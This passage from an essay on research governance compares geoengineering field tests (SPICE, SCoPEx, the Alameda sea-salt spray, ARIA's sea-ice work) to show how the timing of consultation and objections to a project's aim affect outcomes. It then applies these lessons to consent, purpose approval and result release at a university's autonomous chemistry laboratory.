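| A living modified organism | People and wildlife wherever it can survive | Communities near the release site, and national authorities | Separate approval for every transfer |
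| A recipe or DNA sequence that somebody could misuse | Strangers anywhere | Misuse specialists, and a national public dialogue on general limits | A person reviews it before anyone outside receives it |

A university's neighbours can't consent on behalf of a factory worker in another country, however well the university consults them. A laboratory can partly compensate by deciding separately whether to release results. The planner could search freely within its limits, but the laboratory would keep the findings in-house until the right people had checked them.

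This would slow down collaboration, and it wouldn't work if remote users watched each result arrive, because a user in another country would already have the recipe by the time a reviewer saw it. For campaigns that might produce something dangerous, the laboratory should therefore decide before the first run who may see the results, and switch off the live feed to everyone else.

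## What geoengineering experiments show about timing and consent

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting more sunlight into space, for instance with fine particles in the upper atmosphere or brighter clouds over the sea. People dispute even tiny outdoor tests because a successful one could hasten the development of a technology that would alter everyone's climate, and governments have not agreed who would decide whether to use it.

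Neighbours of the example laboratory would mainly worry about fire and noise. The geoengineering tests described here posed very little physical danger, yet three of the four projects had to abandon their outdoor work.

### SPICE and its stage gate

The SPICE project (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) began in Britain in 2010. The Engineer's *Cancellation for field study in climate-change project* puts its budget at £1.6 million and describes the long-term idea, a 20 km pipe that would carry particles into the stratosphere. The team first wanted to hang a 1 km hose from a helium balloon and pump water up it at 100 kg an hour, to see how the wind moved the balloon and hose. The test would have sprayed about 150 litres of water, roughly a bathful.

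A presentation on the website of the US National Academies gives two accurate descriptions of the experiment: a balloon spraying water over Cambridgeshire, and the UK's first field trial of climate-engineering technology. An ordinary safety review would have dealt only with the first description.

The research councils that paid for SPICE therefore added a stage gate, based on the responsible innovation approach. An aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, two social scientists and someone from a civil society group sat on the panel. As Fondazione Bassetti (2013) explains, they judged the team's answers to a set of criteria, then advised the councils whether the test should go ahead and on what conditions. There were five criteria:

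1. The team has identified the risks, and they are managed and acceptable.
2. The test complies with the relevant regulations.
3. The team explains the nature and purpose of the project clearly.
4. It has described possible applications and impacts, and has a way to keep reviewing them.
5. It has a way to find out what the public and other interested parties think.

In June 2011 the panel was satisfied with the first two but wanted more work on the other three. The councils postponed the test that September, and dozens of campaign groups called for them to cancel it.

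Parkhill and Pidgeon reported on public workshops that the councils had requested for the gate, in which about 30 people took part. Almost all were willing to let the trial proceed, but very few were comfortable with using stratospheric particles (Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues, 2013, *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project*). The councils therefore could not have treated permission for the balloon trial as support for the technology.

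The team cancelled the test in May 2012. According to SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*, the project's leader, Matthew Watson, cited the lack of international agreement on how to govern such research and a possible conflict of interest, because two team members had applied for a patent on the hose system before SPICE began. Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* adds a more practical reason: the main funder had not cleared the gate, so the team was not allowed to spend the money.

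Supporters of the gate can fairly say that it worked, because it gave people time to ask what the test was for and who might profit before any launch. Answers given after a launch would have looked like excuses. One scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre regretted the cancellation but thought the uncleared gate was reason enough to postpone.

Critics think a harmless test produced no data because of an argument about something else. Hugh Hunt, an engineer on the team, told the Science Media Centre that geoengineering would probably be cheap enough for somebody to use with or without international agreement. If he is right, stopping a British balloon test leaves the world less informed without making it safer. Opponents of geoengineering had the opposite complaint, that a gate makes the research look respectable by focusing on how to do it well.

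The critics are partly right. The team could explain itself better and declare its patents, but it could not produce an international agreement. A stage gate that depends on something nobody in the project can deliver amounts to a refusal, and the funder should say so.

### SCoPEx and the flight that would release nothing

Harvard University's SCoPEx project (Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment) planned to release up to about 2 kg of mineral dust from a balloon 20 km up and measure how it behaved. Harvard set up an independent advisory committee in 2019 to review the science, the safety and the plans for public engagement. The committee could recommend that Harvard stop the project, but the university would make the final decision.

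The first flight, planned for June 2021 from a space centre near Kiruna in northern Sweden, would have tested only the balloon and its equipment. Nobody had consulted the Saami, an Indigenous people of northern Europe whose homeland includes Kiruna. Because the flight would release nothing, it was easy to think of it as engineering and leave public discussion until later.

In early 2021 the Saami Council and Swedish environmental groups demanded that the advisory committee cancel the flight. The Council's *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* objects to the technology itself, which it says carries "risks of catastrophic consequences". *Dimming the midnight sun?*, a study of the dispute, identifies two objections in the letter, one to the lack of any consultation and the other to the project's aims.

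The committee recommended in March 2021 that Harvard suspend the flight until it had consulted people in Sweden, and the Swedish Space Corporation withdrew. SCoPEx never flew, and Harvard ended it in March 2024. The Saami Council welcomed the news and said that even the intention to study such methods had been in "stark contrast" to its principles.

The committee had expected the release of particles to raise the hard questions, but for the Saami Council the first piece of hardware already raised them, because the Council objected to where the work was heading.

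### The sea-salt test in Alameda

In April 2024, researchers from the University of Washington began spraying tiny sea salt particles across the deck of the USS *Hornet*, an aircraft carrier that is now a museum in Alameda, California. The city told them to stop about a month later.

The researchers and the city disagree about what the city knew. The researchers said they told Alameda officials about the study before it began, and that the officials asked for a more detailed review only after media attention, according to the University of Washington's *Cloud brightening study in California is halted by local officials*. But the City of Alameda's *City statement regarding small-scale atmospheric studies* (2024) lists a lack of notice to the city and the public among the council's concerns. Both accounts could be true if some officials had heard about the spraying but the elected council had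 not.

The city could intervene because it was the museum's landlord. It said the experiment violated the lease, then hired experts to examine whether the spray could harm people, animals or the bay. The experts found little to no risk (*Council Votes Unanimously to End Climate Experiment*, Alameda Post). All five council members still voted to end the experiment in the early hours of 5 June (Karlamangla and Flavelle, 2024, *California City Leaders End Cloud-Brightening Test, Overruling Staff*).

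The council also wanted more analysis of health effects, disliked having the spray so close to the public, especially young people, and complained that the researchers had not contacted air and water regulators. Environmental groups feared that the test could lead to widespread geoengineering, according to The Daily Climate's *Local officials end cloud brightening experiment in Alameda, California*.

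According to CBS News, the researchers replied that the salt studies "were not cloud brightening activities". This was true of the spray on the deck, which was too weak to alter a cloud. But the work was part of the university's Marine Cloud Brightening programme, and a later version of the device could have sprayed salt into clouds. Records that journalists obtained in 2025 showed the team had also been planning a much larger test over the ocean. People who saw the deck test as a first step had therefore understood the plan correctly, even if they were mistaken about the salt.

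### ARIA's outdoor experiments

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, has tried to learn from these failures. In May 2025 it announced 22 projects in a £56.8 million programme on climate cooling. Five of the projects include outdoor experiments. Each experiment must be small and non-toxic, and its effects must disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible.

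ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling* describes five phases of an experiment. A team first designs the experiment and looks for possible sites. It then meets local people, who can help shape the experiment, while independent assessors publish reports on its environmental effects and legality. The experiment can begin only after an oversight committee and ARIA's leaders have reviewed the plan. Afterwards, the team returns to the community with its results.

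The oversight committee advises ARIA's chief executive, who makes the final decision. But ARIA publishes the committee's advice and the chief executive's reply before an experiment starts, and committee members may publicly criticise the decision. ARIA puts an experiment on hold if local support is insufficient, according to its *Programme oversight + governance*. All the funded teams have also promised to publish their data and let other researchers use their patents free of charge. That deals with part of the SPICE problem, although a researcher's reputation or company could still depend on a good result.

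Some of the people involved know the earlier cases well. The committee includes Jack Stilgoe, who helped design the SPICE gate, and Shuchi Talati, who served on the SCoPEx advisory committee. Watson now leads an ARIA-funded project that flies drones through volcanic plumes.

The experiments have reached very different stages:

| Experiment | What happens outdoors | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
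| Thickening sea ice in Nunavut, Canada | Pumps spread seawater on the ice in winter, where it freezes | The first ARIA-funded season began in January; the next should run from January to March 2027 |
| Brightening clouds over the Great Barrier Reef, Australia | Seawater spray | Continues an older Australian programme, with more outdoor tests planned |
| Brightening clouds in Britain | Bursts of seawater spray lasting 5 to 10 minutes | No confirmed site; not before 2028, and needs further funding |
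| Charging fog in Britain | Small drones charge a patch of fog the size of a football field | Equipment tests and monitoring this winter; charging in winter 2027 if approved |
| Ageing mineral dust in the stratosphere | A glider carries milligrams up in a container and brings them back | No confirmed site; Britain or another country |

Only the sea-ice experiment has gone through the approval process so far. Its teams obtained free, prior and informed consent from the communities of Cambridge Bay and Qikiqtarjuaq, meaning that people there agreed beforehand, knew what they were agreeing to and could have refused. One team had presented its work to a local hunters' and trappers' organisation as early as winter 2023. Symes (2026) reports in *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASI)* that local elders and hunters influenced the design and that residents were to work on the research teams.

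In December 2025, ARIA's Exploring Climate Cooling Oversight Committee (2025) recommended approval but asked whether local consent was enough. It wanted ARIA to make its "best effort" to also obtain consent from national and international Inuit bodies, and to consider postponing if they had not consented by the start date. The test was small, but the committee noted that the teams discuss scaling up such methods in their own mission statements. It warned that the experiments had "a meaning beyond the particular place and time".

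Ilan Gur, then the chief executive, replied nine days later. In ARIA's *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASi) outdoor experiment series* (2025), he accepted the two communities' consent as sufficient and approved the money. ARIA would try hard to consult the wider Inuit bodies before work began, but would work towards their consent over time. Work was due to begin in mid-January, which left about four weeks for consultation, including Christmas. Gur also approved the funding before an independent assessment had confirmed that the project was legal, although he made that assessment a condition. ARIA's *Environmental Information Regulations 2004 (“EIR”) Request* (2026) records that a Canadian law firm later concluded that the project had all the permits it needed for the 2026 season.

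In July the Inuit Circumpolar Council directed its leaders, in the *2026 Iqaluit Declaration* (2026), to monitor and respond to the governance of geoengineering. That passage takes no position on the sea-ice tests. International agreement looks no closer than it did when SPICE ended. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes three crisis simulations in which 35 specialists played governments and other parties. In all three, the players failed to agree on rules for putting particles into the stratosphere.

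### Late consultation or an unacceptable aim

| Case | Physical risk | Timing of consultation | Who held a veto | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE balloon | A tethered balloon and a bathful of water | Workshops after the project had its funding, but before the test | The research councils | The team cancelled the test in 2012; desk and laboratory work continued |
| SCoPEx test flight | That of an ordinary balloon flight | None with the Saami before the team chose the site | Harvard and the Swedish Space Corporation | No flight; Harvard ended the project in 2024 |
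| Alameda sea salt | Little to none, according to the city's experts | After spraying began | The city council, as landlord | A unanimous vote to end it |
| ARIA sea ice | Small; effects on local ecology are still under study | Before ARIA approved the money | ARIA's chief executive and Nunavut's permit authorities; the two communities could withdraw consent | Under way |

The table does not show that consulting people earlier would have saved the experiments. Alameda is the best evidence that it would have, because the researchers could have dealt with two of the council's complaints, about notice and contact with regulators, months earlier. They could also have moved the spray away from a museum full of children. But by June the council had a favourable safety review and could have let the work resume on new conditions. It refused, perhaps because it no longer trusted the researchers, or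 perhaps because some members or residents disliked the experiment's purpose.

SCoPEx is better evidence for the other explanation, that opponents rejected the whole aim. The Saami Council did complain about the lack of consultation, but its 2024 statement leaves little doubt that it would have opposed a well-run flight too. An early meeting would probably have produced the same refusal, but before Harvard had chosen a site and a date. Even when early consultation can't prevent a refusal, less planning is wasted.

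Neither explanation fits SPICE very well. The workshops took place before the test, and most participants would have allowed it. The campaign groups opposed the aim, but the team gave the patent and the lack of international rules as its reasons for cancelling the test. Disclosing the patent earlier might have resolved that problem, but it could not have supplied the missing rules.

The sea-ice experiment consulted people earlier and went ahead, but it also has a different purpose. People in Cambridge Bay live with the loss of the ice and might benefit if it lasted longer. According to a June 2026 study reported in Linternaute's *Regeler l'Arctique pour sauver la planète* (2026), thickening the ice should be seen more as local adaptation than as a way to change the global climate. If so, the people who consented are nearly the same people the technology would affect. No village could consent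 on the same basis to the release of particles that spread around the world.

ARIA's glider experiment could be a fairer test of the timing explanation. Like the Swedish flight, it would release nothing and would contribute to research on particles in the stratosphere, but ARIA has promised to consult people first. If the chosen community and the main campaign groups accept the experiment, that explanation will look stronger. If they object as strongly as the Saami Council did, the main problem was probably the aim of the research.

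Four cases can't settle the matter, and three of them are known because they failed. *Taking it outside* (Low, Baum and Sovacool, 2022) examines opposition to 21 early climate experiments, including some that remove carbon dioxide from the air. A useful next study would compare early and late consultation among experiments with the same aim, and include those that nobody opposed.

For now, the most plausible answer is that each explanation applies to different people. Late consultation can turn someone with no firm view into an opponent, as may have happened in Alameda, but it matters much less to someone who already thinks the research should not be done.

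### Disputes over what a laboratory is for

Autonomous laboratories could face both kinds of opposition. The people who run the example laboratory can tell them apart by asking whether each objection would remain if the experiments were perfectly safe.

| Objection | Would it remain? | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke could reach my flat | No | Less solvent on the bench, a second vapour sensor, or no night running |
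| The machine is replacing trained chemists | Yes | A commitment on jobs and training, or a different design |
| The sponsor makes weapons | Yes | A different sponsor or a ban on certain uses |
| Machines should not choose experiments at all | Yes | Possibly nothing short of dropping the project |

Each objection in the decision record should be labelled by kind. Otherwise the university may respond to an objection about weapons by installing a better smoke alarm, and then report that it has dealt with the concern.

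Questions about purpose also have to come before questions about safety. Once the university has accepted a sponsor's money, it can still move a fan or reduce the solvent on the bench, but it will find it very hard to reconsider the laboratory's purpose. The funder and the university's governing body should therefore publish the intended uses and invite objections before they award the grant. They should also disclose any patents, start-up companies and plans for expansion. For example, they should tell the technicians if the planner's developers run a company that promises investors laboratories without staff.

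The six residents' vote on night running comes later and concerns a narrower question. Like the people in the SPICE workshops, they might accept the test but dislike what it could lead to, so the university should not cite their vote as public support for autonomous science.

An autonomous laboratory also poses a problem that the balloon projects did not, because its purpose can change quickly. SPICE's hose had few uses outside that project, but the example laboratory's staff can give the planner a new goal in a few minutes. They could switch it from searching for safer cleaning fluids to searching for a fuel additive for a missile manufacturer, and every run could still stay within the physical limits.

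The operating envelope should therefore list the permitted purposes and sponsors as well as the permitted solvents. A new purpose or sponsor should trigger a reassessment, and the software should block any campaign without an approved purpose. Because somebody could describe a campaign dishonestly, the person who authorises it should compare the stated purpose with what the planner is set to optimise.

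Sometimes people will still object to the purpose of the work after all the meetings. The university can then drop the work, change its purpose, or go ahead and say openly that it is overriding the objection. Holding more meetings in the hope that the objectors will tire would avoid that choice.

The weight the objection deserves depends partly on who would live with the results. Someone in another city who dislikes automated chemistry is entitled to a reasoned answer, but has a weak claim to stop a search for safer cleaning fluids. That person's claim is much stronger if the laboratory is designing an organism that, like a change to the climate, could cross borders.
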